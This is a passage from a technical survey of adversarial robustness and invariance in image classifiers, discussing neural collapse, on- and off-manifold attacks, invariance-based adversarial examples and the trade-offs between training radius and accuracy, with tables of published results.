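| Both blocks | 99.3 percent | 75.3 percent | 70.2 percent |

Removing the consistency term lowered the invariant block's success in the last column to 15.7 percent, so the gain depends on the matched pairs. On the harder task of lifting a cube, the invariant block succeeded only 45.0 percent of the time in normal conditions and 30.3 percent with the camera turned.

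The controller that used both blocks performed about as well as the one that used only the invariant block, and the small differences in the table are well within the variation between training runs. Retaining the variable information therefore did not reduce the controller's tolerance of new camera angles, at least for these changes. When the researchers instead added strong noise directly to the variable block, the controller that used both blocks kept only 44.1 percent of its performance. The other kept 99.9 percent, which was almost guaranteed because it does not use the variable block.

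The separation on real images was good but incomplete. In the lifting task, a change of viewpoint moved the invariant block by 0.18 times the distance between random images, and the variable block by 1.51 times. The experiments did not test pixel noise, so they provide evidence about invariance but not about off-manifold robustness.

### Choosing a method

The table lists what each method makes a network ignore, what the developer has to know beforehand, and a result that would show the method has failed.

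| Method | Directions affected | Knowledge required | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive autoencoder | Those in which the data vary little, mostly normal | Unlabeled data | Reconstructions lose genuine style |
| Denoising autoencoder | Directions of the corruption in which the data vary little | Unlabeled data and a type of corruption | Reconstructions are clean but the representation still moves |
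| Input noise or derivative penalty | All, or those chosen through the covariance | Size and shape of the noise | Accuracy on clean inputs falls |
| Shaped internal noise | Those in which a chosen alteration moves a layer | Clean and altered copies of the same inputs | The gain vanishes for other alterations |
| Adversarial training | Whichever the search finds, mostly normal for pixel attacks | Labels, an attack and a size limit | A different or stronger attack succeeds |
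| Randomized smoothing | All equally, for the final answer only | Size of the noise | Clean accuracy falls, or the answer changes inside the certified radius |
| Diffusion purification | Mostly normal | A generative model of the data and a noise level | The cleaned image shows another class, or an attack on the whole system succeeds |
| Augmentation | Listed transformations, including large ones | A program that transforms inputs without changing their labels | Transformed inputs fail in categories that training showed only untransformed |
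| Tangent propagation | Listed tangent directions, for small changes | Tangent vectors | Moderate transformations still change the answer |
| Removal of a named attribute | Any that reveal the attribute | Attribute labels | A newly trained probe recovers the attribute |
| Paired views | Whatever differs between the views | Suitable pairs | A later task lacks information it needs, or unwanted variation remains |
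| Manifold Tangent Classifier | Normal in the first step, tangent in the third | Unlabeled data, some labels and the number of tangents | A stored tangent leads to another class |
| SplitJEPA | Differences between matched pairs, in the invariant block only | Matched pairs and block sizes | A probe finds unwanted variation in the invariant block |

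## Whether one property brings the other

The four invented encoders show that neither kind of insensitivity guarantees the other. Real networks might still tend to acquire both, since training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Researchers have looked for a link in both directions, and have also asked whether a classifier that classifies new genuine images more accurately is harder to attack.

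### Neural collapse

Developers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because its loss can keep falling long after that point. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase and found four changes that happen together in the last-layer features, the representation from which a network computes its class scores. They called these changes neural collapse.

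1. The features of each class's training images shrink towards the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The weights that compute each class's score line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), which corresponds to the widest equal spacing possible. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The pattern appeared in three kinds of network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. On the training images, this pattern is an extreme form of invariance, with a scatter ratio close to 0.

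Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse makes a network more stable against both random noise and attacks, but they measured only stability against attacks. For each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, they used the DeepFool attack on 100 test images to estimate the smallest change that altered the network's answer, as a fraction of the image's length. This fraction rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first pass through the data with almost no training errors and the last pass. The mean is so much larger than the median that a few combinations must account for most of the increase. Test accuracy also rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points across all 21.

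This timing is weak evidence that collapse causes robustness, because longer training could produce both. The argument about random noise is theoretical and concerns noise in the features. If each feature vector is its class mean plus a little Gaussian noise, equally spaced means give the fewest errors. The argument doesn't cover noise in the image, which the earlier layers may amplify. For example, the encoder (a + 10n) is perfectly collapsed on genuine inputs but fragile to noise.

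### Attacking collapsed networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested the link directly. They trained two image networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the features collapsed, and then altered the training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel hardly affected the collapse. A PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0, and the features of images with the same true label no longer formed a cluster.

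When the attacked images were grouped by the class the network wrongly assigned them, each group's average feature vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, though the lengths varied. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. It can also happen with the encoder (a + 10n), where setting n to −0.2 moves an input of class +1 exactly onto the point for class −1.

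The two papers' results are compatible because Papyan and colleagues measured how much the smallest successful change grew during late training, while Su and colleagues tested whether a change of fixed size succeeded. When pixels are scaled as in the 2020 experiments, a change of 8/255 at every pixel is about an eighth of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image, or five times the median gain. A network could therefore achieve the median gain and still fail on every attacked image.

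Collapse returned when Su and colleagues used adversarial training. Once the networks classified all the attacked training images correctly, clean and attacked images gathered around the same class means, with more scatter among the attacked ones. But robustness does not require this arrangement. Su and colleagues also trained robust networks with TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for differences between the outputs for clean and attacked copies of an image. Relative to the distances between classes, the within-class scatter of these networks was about ten times that of the adversarially trained networks, and their class means did not approach equal spacing.

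On test images, the features of ordinary networks did not collapse, and those of adversarially trained networks were even further from doing so.

In ordinary networks, a classifier that chose the class with the nearest mean in an early layer was right on about 40 percent of the attacked images, though the full network was right on none of the attacked training images. This suggests that much of the damage arises in later layers. But the attack targeted the full network's output, so an attack aimed at the early layer might defeat that classifier too.

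### More training data and two kinds of attack

A classifier that makes fewer errors on new images handles within-class variation better on average. Stutz and colleagues tested whether it is also harder to attack. They kept the network design fixed and varied only the number of training images, from 250 to 40,000, training five networks at each training set size. The datasets were FONTS (their artificial letters with a known manifold), EMNIST, FashionMNIST, and CelebA, where the task was to label faces as male or female.

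They attacked every network with an ordinary attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an on-manifold attack, which searched the codes of a decoder as described earlier. The ordinary attacks changed images in directions almost perpendicular to the manifold.

As the training set grew, test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The relation between the two was strong on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on FashionMNIST, where the decoder's images were less like real errors. More training data improved the networks' accuracy but hardly changed their robustness to the ordinary attack.

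A ceiling effect could explain part of the second result. In fully connected networks, the ordinary attack succeeded almost every time regardless of test error, so its success rate had little room to rise and could hide a small improvement. Attacks with a limit on total length are more informative because they succeeded less often, and their success rate also stayed roughly constant as test error changed.

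Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, since an on-manifold adversarial example is an error on an image that could occur. The two are closely related but not identical, because a classifier with 1 percent test error could still have a rare error close to nearly every image.

### Training on each kind of attack

On-manifold adversarial training trains the network on the images that the on-manifold attack finds. On FONTS it reduced test error substantially, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on FashionMNIST, where the decoder matched the data less well. Stutz and colleagues then replaced the decoder with a search for the most damaging combination of shifts, shears, scaling and rotation. This restored the gain on both datasets and worked better than applying the same transformations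 at random. None of these methods made the networks noticeably more resistant to ordinary attacks.

The decoder also has to generate images that stay within their class. On-manifold training with a single decoder for all classes slightly worsened accuracy, because some generated images crossed into another class but kept their original label.

Ordinary adversarial training made the networks more robust, but on FONTS it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy as normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the attacks, because the network has to learn the task and also learn to ignore noise patterns that no genuine image contains. Combining both kinds of adversarial training recovered some accuracy but lost some robustness.

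### Whether robustness and accuracy must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Stutz and colleagues discuss a simplified version in which each input is two numbers and the label y is −1 or +1. The first number equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. The second is Gaussian with mean 3y and standard deviation 1. An attacker may shift the second number by 6.

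| Classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Second number | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

The second number predicts the class better than the first unless an attacker changes it. Shifting it by 6 makes its values in one class look exactly like those in the other, so a robust classifier has to rely on the first number and makes more errors when there is no attack. The original argument uses many weak clues instead of the second number, and the attacker needs to shift each of them only slightly.

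Stutz and colleagues object that such an attack changes the true label. For example, an input of class +1 with the values −1 and 3 has the values −1 and −3 after the attack, which makes it about 600 million times as likely to belong to class −1 as to class +1. By their definition this is not an adversarial example, because the original label is no longer the most likely one. If a classifier still predicted +1, it would be making the opposite mistake, and the input would be an invariance-based adversarial example.

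The disagreement is about how to label an altered input. Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label, whereas Stutz and colleagues take the label from the data distribution and acknowledge that another definition could lead to another conclusion. For photographs the original label is often the natural choice, since a cat can still look like a cat after thousands of tiny changes. The objection from Stutz and colleagues therefore weakens the toy example but does not show that real data are free of such conflicts. The experiments with more data show that accuracy can rise without reducing robustness, but they do not settle the matter, because the robust networks still needed adversarial training and, on FONTS, more images to reach the same accuracy.

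### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

One explanation for why ordinary attacks leave the manifold is that it has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated between 9 and 38 intrinsic dimensions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images have 784 and 3,072 pixel values respectively. The dimension gap, g, is the ambient dimension D (the number of pixel values) minus the intrinsic dimension d.

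Haldar and colleagues assume that genuine inputs form k clusters. Each cluster has a d-dimensional signal, placed in D dimensions without distortion, and a random offset shared by all its members. The offset has standard deviation τ in each dimension, and every input also has a little noise. They prove that a two-layer network trained to convergence on these inputs correctly classifies new inputs of the same kind, with a probability that approaches 1 as D grows.

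They also proved that, with high probability, an off-manifold change exists that makes the network misclassify such an input. Apart from constant factors, its total length is at most

d / (c√(kgτ²)),

and its largest change to any one coordinate is at most

d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ),

where c is the share of clusters that belong to the less common label. The assumptions limit τ² to the order of d/D, and at that size the first bound levels off as the gap grows, while the second falls to 0. An example shows how both can happen. A perturbation of length 1.5 spread evenly over 784 pixel values changes each by 0.054, but spread over 307,200 values it changes each by only 0.003.

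The weakness comes from the offsets. At convergence, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training inputs, so they contain the offsets as well as the signal. The normal part of an offset helps the network fit its labels but carries none of the signal, and an attacker can push the input along it. Melamed and colleagues described a different mechanism, in which normal weight components are left over from the random starting values. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, small starting weights or a penalty on large weights helped only slightly.

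The theorem gives only upper limits on the size of attack required, so experiments have to test whether vulnerability grows with the gap. Adding a grey border to MNIST images raises the ambient dimension without changing the distance between any two images. With wider borders, attacks of smaller total length fooled the network, and the required length levelled off as predicted. In another test, networks were trained to distinguish dogs from churches at resolutions of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed with resolution, but the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attacks with the same limit per pixel.

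Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the gap, because the adversarial examples fill a small region around the data in every dimension. Covering that region takes more training data, which is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs more data.

### The dimpled-manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture the genuine images as a thin sheet with examples of both classes scattered over it. In their account, the decision boundary settles close to the sheet during the first few passes through the data (the clinging phase), rather than cutting through it to separate the classes. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary bends slightly below the examples of one class and above those of the other.

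The encoder a + 10n gives a flat version of this picture. Its boundary, the plane n = −a/10, is almost parallel to the sheet of genuine inputs, passing 0.1 below the inputs with a = 1 and 0.1 above those with a = −1. These inputs therefore cross the boundary by moving a tenth as far off the sheet as they would have to move along it.

According to the model, steep changes in the normal directions make training easier, because shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes. The same steepness places adversarial examples close to every image. Adversarial training has to push the boundary further away, which makes the dimples deeper. Deeper dimples require sharper bends, which could reduce accuracy.

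Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in two- and three-dimensional data. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped quickly and then fluctuated. This is weaker evidence of clinging because the distance was already small before training. In a more direct test, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and split each attack into a part normal to it and a part tangent to it. In their examples, the normal part alone nearly changed the network's answer. The tangent part barely affected the scores, although it changed the image in recognizable ways, such as opening the loops of an 8 to turn it into a 2. Attacks restricted to the estimated manifold had to be much larger than attacks restricted to the normal directions.

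### Evidence that on-manifold attacks can be stronger

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. One of their attacks changes the latent code of an image generator, much like the on-manifold attack by Stutz and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under this attack and under an ordinary pixel attack.

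| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8 percent | 5.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 80.7 percent | 50.2 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Adversarial, on generator codes | 78.9 percent | 3.2 percent | 26.7 percent |
| Both kinds of adversarial training | 79.2 percent | 49.8 percent | 28.5 percent |

The generator attack was only slightly stronger than the pixel attack against the ordinary network. But on MNIST it was weaker, leaving 10.7 percent accuracy compared with 3.9 percent, and on ImageNet both attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero. The attacks differed much more in their effect on networks trained against pixel attacks, which had little protection against changes to the generator's codes. Training on the codes gave no protection against pixel attacks.

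The MNIST result also shows the difference between average and worst-case invariance. The ordinary network classified 98.8 percent of clean digits correctly, but only 10.7 percent after the generator attack.

It is doubtful, though, that these attacks stay on the manifold or preserve the label. The generator attack has no limit on pixel distance, and Xiao and colleagues note that its images can lie far from the originals. It may therefore succeed because it makes larger changes, and some of its images may no longer show the original class. Training on generator codes raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7 to 78.1 percent but lowered it by 13 points on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the quality of the generator also matters.

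Their second attack does limit the pixel distance, and it allows changes only along the directions in which a class's training images vary most, found by principal component analysis. Attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network along the top 500 directions reduced its accuracy to 12 percent, compared with 22 percent for the bottom 500 and 5 percent with no restriction. But Haldar and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has at most about 32 intrinsic dimensions. If that is roughly right, more than 90 percent of the 500 directions are normal to the manifold at any given image. The test compares directions of high and low variance across the whole collection, and most directions in both groups may lead off the manifold.

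The choice of distance also affects which kind of attack looks stronger. Haldar and colleagues' theory gives similar bounds on total length for on-manifold and off-manifold attacks, and the off-manifold attack has a clear advantage only when the limit applies to each pixel. The most secure finding from Xiao and colleagues is therefore that protection against one attack did not carry over to the other. MNIST networks trained on both attacks together resisted both, with accuracies of about 96 percent.

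### What robust encoders retain

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) provide evidence in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that training for robustness does not make a representation invariant to within-class variation. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and a reduced version of it, with and without adversarial training, and tried to recover images from the networks' last-layer features.

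The method starts with one image, the source, and adjusts its pixels until its features match those of another image, the target. With an ordinary network, the result had almost the same features as the target but often still looked like the source. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target, even when the source was random noise or the target came from a class the network had never seen.

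Limiting how much the pixels could change made the difference between ordinary and robust networks clearer. A small change to the source could match the target's features in an ordinary network, but a close match in a robust network required a change far larger than those used in training.

The robust encoders evidently kept more than the class, since Engstrom and colleagues could recover a particular dog from their features. They call these encoders approximately invertible because the recovered images matched the targets in their main visual features but not in every detail. They did not separately measure which kinds of within-class variation the encoders kept.

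After adversarial training, Su and colleagues studied networks that had learned to classify every attacked training image correctly, and found collapse in the training images but not in test images. Engstrom and colleagues recovered test images, so the two results need not conflict. Even a tightly clustered representation can retain detail in small differences, as the encoder (a, 0.001s) does with style.

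Adversarial training can still affect how an encoder responds to genuine variation, as Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani found for smooth deformations. The detail that a robust encoder keeps may help a handwriting examiner, but someone using the encoder to sort mail would need to test whether it ignores slant and stroke width.

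## Choosing how much robustness to impose

Adversarial training, randomized smoothing and derivative penalties all have a strength the developer must choose. In adversarial training, it is the radius ε, the size of the largest input change that should not change the network's prediction. The same radius usually applies in every direction around every training image, so the network must predict the same class throughout a ball around each image. If the ball contains an input of another class, a network that meets this requirement will misclassify that input.

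For digit images, the limit on perturbation size often applies to each pixel separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.4 lets an attacker fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. A limit of 0.5 lets the attacker set every pixel of any image to 0.5. Images of all classes then look identical, so a classifier can label them correctly for at most one class.

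### Two failures inside the same ball

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways for a classifier f to fail within the radius ε. Let O(x) be the label people give an image x, or "no label" if they can't recognise a digit. Suppose f labels x correctly, and x* is a changed version of x within distance ε of it.

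- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that people would still give x* the original label.
- In an invariance-based adversarial example, f(x*) = f(x), but people give x* the label of a different class.

If no change within the radius alters the human label, the second failure cannot occur there. But pixel distance does not always match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with people's labels if, for any input x, every input of the same class is closer to x than any input of another class. Pixel distance fails this test because the slanted 9 was closer to a 4 than to another 9.

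Suppose a thin 9 is 6 units from the nearest 4 and 8 units from a thick 9. If the network must give the same label to everything within 5 units of the thin 9, the thick 9 falls outside this ball and the network may still misclassify it. A radius of 8 includes the thick 9 but also the 4, which the network must then label a 9. No radius includes the thick 9 and excludes the 4, so a ball is the wrong shape for specifying which differences the network should ignore. The network could still learn to classify the thick 9 from other training examples, so this example doesn't prove that every network must make one error or the other.

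A fully aligned distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a measure, one could store a single example of each digit and label any new image by its closest example. The label would always be right, because an image is closer to inputs of its own class than to any others. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes. This result does not rule out measures that are imperfect but better than pixel distance.

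### Digits that people relabel

To test whether real defences fail in this way, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 random MNIST test digits under each of two limits, one on how many pixels changed and one on how much each pixel changed. Their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find one close to the test image. Under the first limit, it copied only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit, which averaged about 26 pixels in successful cases. Under the second, it moved every pixel's value towards its value in the other image by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand.

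Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55 percent | – |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21 percent | 26 percent |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37 percent | 88 percent |

The gap between 37 and 88 percent suggests that the program missed many label-changing edits within the limit. People rarely disagreed about the unaltered digits, so bad handwriting does not explain the results.

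The researchers tested several networks on the images whose human label had changed. The next table gives the share of these images on which each network's label matched the new human label. Binary-ABS is a defence that had performed well against ordinary attacks.

| Network | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 percent | 33 percent | 51 percent |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 56 percent | 0 percent | 16 percent |
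| Binary-ABS | 47 percent | 0 percent | 8 percent |

The middle column rests on only about 20 images, but the undefended network did best in every column.

One network was proven to classify at least 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automated examples, including those that had not changed people's labels, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time and agreed with people 63 percent of the time. (The paper's introduction puts this agreement at 60 percent.) On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. Both agreement rates almost exactly match the shares of images that people had not relabeled. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change to the image has made that label wrong.

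As the training radius rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed less with people on the relabeled digits. Even networks trained at less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a small radius reduces the problem without removing it. The side effect also appeared at sizes where training gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 withstood only 6 percent of ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than the undefended network to label-changing edits of that size.

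### Why accuracy on ordinary digits hides the problem

An overly robust network can still score well on MNIST because the digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. Two digits of different classes may therefore never come within the training radius of each other, even though people would recognise many images in between. The training data then provide no evidence that the radius is too large.

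Tramèr and colleagues also point to features that are too robust. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8 in general, but it is fairly predictive within MNIST and remains useful after changes of 0.4 per pixel. In their simplified data, one number is −0.5 or +0.5 and always determines the true label. A second is −1 or +1 and nearly always agrees in sign with the first in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second number withstands any change below 1, but changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 alters the true label without changing the classifier's output.

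Augmentation can help when a developer knows that the second number is irrelevant, because randomising it during training forces the network to use the first. On MNIST, the researchers rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding the adversarial change. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the relabeled digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation also made training at large radii harder. That difficulty is a useful warning, because success at those radii requires misclassifying some images.

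### Excessive invariance without robust training

The undefended network's 51 percent at a limit of 0.4 shows that ordinary training also produces networks that ignore changes they should respond to. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) had introduced invariance-based adversarial examples to describe this problem, without limiting the size of the change.

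Researchers built an invertible image network, which turns each image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values and can run backwards to recover the image. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the scores of the first. The network's error rate was 29.5 percent, close to the 30.4 percent of a standard ResNet-18. A gradient-based search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, so the weakness was not limited to invertible networks.

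Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards scores that predict the label but doesn't reward using every available clue. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs not used as class scores, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the class into the scores. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then reported, a year before the fuller MNIST study, that robust training made vision classifiers more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class but not the model's prediction.

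These findings concern answers and class scores. The experiments on recovering images from a robust encoder's features showed that those features can keep much detail. A change in the input can alter the features without changing the final answer.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested much larger changes, altering CIFAR-10 images by an L2 norm of about 16 while keeping the attacked network's answer correct. That network stayed at 100 percent accuracy, but a second network recognised only 48.5 percent of the images. Random noise of the same norm reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15 percent. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success, which is unsurprising because the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel allows an L2 norm of only about 1.7. Most of the altered images become colour noise rather than another class, so they belong under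 "no label". The only direct evidence on whether humans can recognise them is a pilot with five people.

### The safe radius for photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image dataset on which networks could be trained to withstand large changes. They expected the same conflict to appear in photographs once networks became more robust on them. In their ImageNet example, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because a small change is enough to cover the object.

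In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks of up to 316 million weights on as many as 300 million generated images. Their best network classified 74 percent of attacked images correctly at 8/255, compared with about 71 percent for earlier work. Extrapolating from the smaller runs, they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90 percent regardless of computing power.

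They then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10 percent of all attacked images. A network could therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark only by labeling those images wrongly. The human study was small, and attacks on a robust network tend to produce more changes that also mislead people. Even so, the result suggests that 8/255, a standard radius for CIFAR-10, is too large for some images.

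In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected altered images more than half the time at a perturbation size of 4/255 and over 80 percent of the time at 8/255. These rates matter if an attacker has to avoid notice, but they are weak evidence about whether the alteration changes the label, because people can easily see speckle on a 7 and still read it as a 7.

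More training data has not closed the gap in robustness between models and people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found that even the best failed in cases that people handled easily. The models also responded differently to spatial and stylistic changes, so one overall robustness score would not show where they fail.

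### Three regimes as the penalty rises

A radius that changes no labels may still be too large for the network being trained. Srinivas and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods at many strengths: a penalty on the gradient, a penalty on changes caused by noise, randomized smoothing, and adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total length.

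To separate the two sensitivities, they trained an autoencoder with a 128-number code and used it to find 128 tangent directions at each image. They projected random noise onto either the tangent or the normal directions, added it to the image as a perturbation of fixed length, and measured how far the vector of class probabilities moved. The results fell into three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy |
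|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than on-manifold at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply |

The penalties themselves do not favour any direction. Srinivas and colleagues split the squared length of the gradient into a tangent part and a normal part. They argue, but do not prove, that training reduces the normal part first because doing so does not conflict with fitting the training labels, whereas reducing the tangent part does. Their argument assumes that the directions between classes are tangent, as they can be on the connected surface of a single autoencoder.

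The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose gradient lies along the manifold. Nobody has that classifier for photographs, so the researchers used a diffusion model instead. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image x at noise level σ, the model's score is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They compared this score with the trained classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from another network's activations. The similarity rose with the penalty, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels showed the same decline when the penalty was too strong.

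The score is an imperfect proxy for the ideal classifier's gradient. The score gives the direction that makes an image more plausible, while the gradient gives the direction that makes one class more likely than the others. Both can lie along the manifold and still point in different directions. The tangent estimate is also high, with about four times as many directions as Haldar and colleagues' highest estimate for CIFAR-10. The peak is therefore only an approximate setting.

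A further experiment avoided estimating tangents by placing a letter A, which carried no information about the label, above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much more pronounced in an adversarially trained network. Robust training therefore reduced sensitivity more in some directions than in others.

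*SORA* (2026) shows how much accuracy can change with the radius. It compares fast adversarial training methods, including N-FGSM and MultiGrad, on CIFAR-10 over a range of radii. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones.

| Training radius | N-FGSM | MultiGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4 and 66.4 percent | 87.6 and 66.5 percent |
| 8/255 | 79.1 and 48.7 percent | 80.6 and 43.3 percent |
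| 12/255 | 69.4 and 37.5 percent | 73.5 and 36.7 percent |
| 16/255 | 61.2 and 29.2 percent | 74.9 and 0.0 percent |

The test attack evidently grows with the training radius, so only the clean figures are comparable between rows. In the last MultiGrad cell, clean accuracy rises slightly while robustness disappears. This would look like an improvement from clean accuracy alone, so each step of a sweep also needs testing against a strong attack. The loss in accuracy also depends on the data. On the medical and biological images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), doubling the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered test accuracy only slightly.

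### Rotations and shifts against pixel robustness

Too much pixel robustness can be harmful, but so can invariance, because making a network ignore rotations or shifts sometimes makes it easier to attack by changing pixel values in its input.

Researchers first had to establish that invariance to within-class variation and robustness to off-manifold perturbation were separate problems. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that leading image networks failed under small rotations and translations, and that ordinary augmentation helped relatively little. Gradient searches could reliably find the worst pixel change but not the worst rotation.

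*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gave a theoretical case in which robustness to pixel noise and robustness to small shifts nearly exclude each other. In it, one pixel is a strong clue to the class and many others are weak clues. A network that withstands pixel noise has to rely on the strong clue, but a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak clues.

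*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses an even simpler task, telling a white dot (pixel value +1) from a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0). If the dot stays in one place, a linear classifier can read that pixel alone, and reaching the boundary takes a change of length 1. If the dot can be anywhere, the best linear classifier gives all d pixels the same weight, 1/√d. A white dot then scores 1/√d and a black dot −1/√d, so a change of length 1/√d is enough to reach the boundary, which is 0.036 for a 28-by-28 image.

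Infinitely wide convolutional networks with built-in shift invariance provably arrive at the same fragile rule, and trained networks behaved similarly. The weakness comes from the solution that training finds, because shift invariance also allows a more robust rule. Comparing the brightest pixel with the darkest works wherever the dot is, and no perturbation shorter than about 0.71 can change the result.

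Their best-controlled experiment on real data varied the padding around MNIST digits in otherwise identical networks. With more padding, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18 to 98 percent, but resistance to pixel attacks fell. The same pattern appeared across larger networks, though these differed in many other ways. The result was the opposite on an artificial data set whose classes consisted of waves of different frequencies. There, the average change needed to fool the shift-invariant network was about twice as large as for a fully connected one (0.272 compared with 0.129, with the smallest training set). Shifting a wave produces a combination of patterns already in its class, so invariance adds no new dimensions to the data.

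Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, proved a more general bound. In their data, one number matches the label with probability p and does not change under rotation, while many weaker predictors do. If accuracy under pixel attack is at least 1 − η, accuracy on rotated inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and 95 percent accuracy under attack, the limit is 45 percent. However, a classifier that reads only the first number reaches 90 percent on both measures, so the theorem allows both to improve up to p and rules out only exceeding p on both at once.

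The experiments are more informative. The table shows results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction and pixel attacks of up to 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary images | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 percent | 0.1 percent | 34.0 percent |
| Rotated images | 85.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 83.8 percent |
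| Adversarial | 80.1 percent | 44.9 percent | 33.1 percent |
| Adversarial, then rotated images | 85.5 percent | 0.0 percent | 84.0 percent |
| Rotated images, then adversarial | 81.0 percent | 45.8 percent | 33.2 percent |
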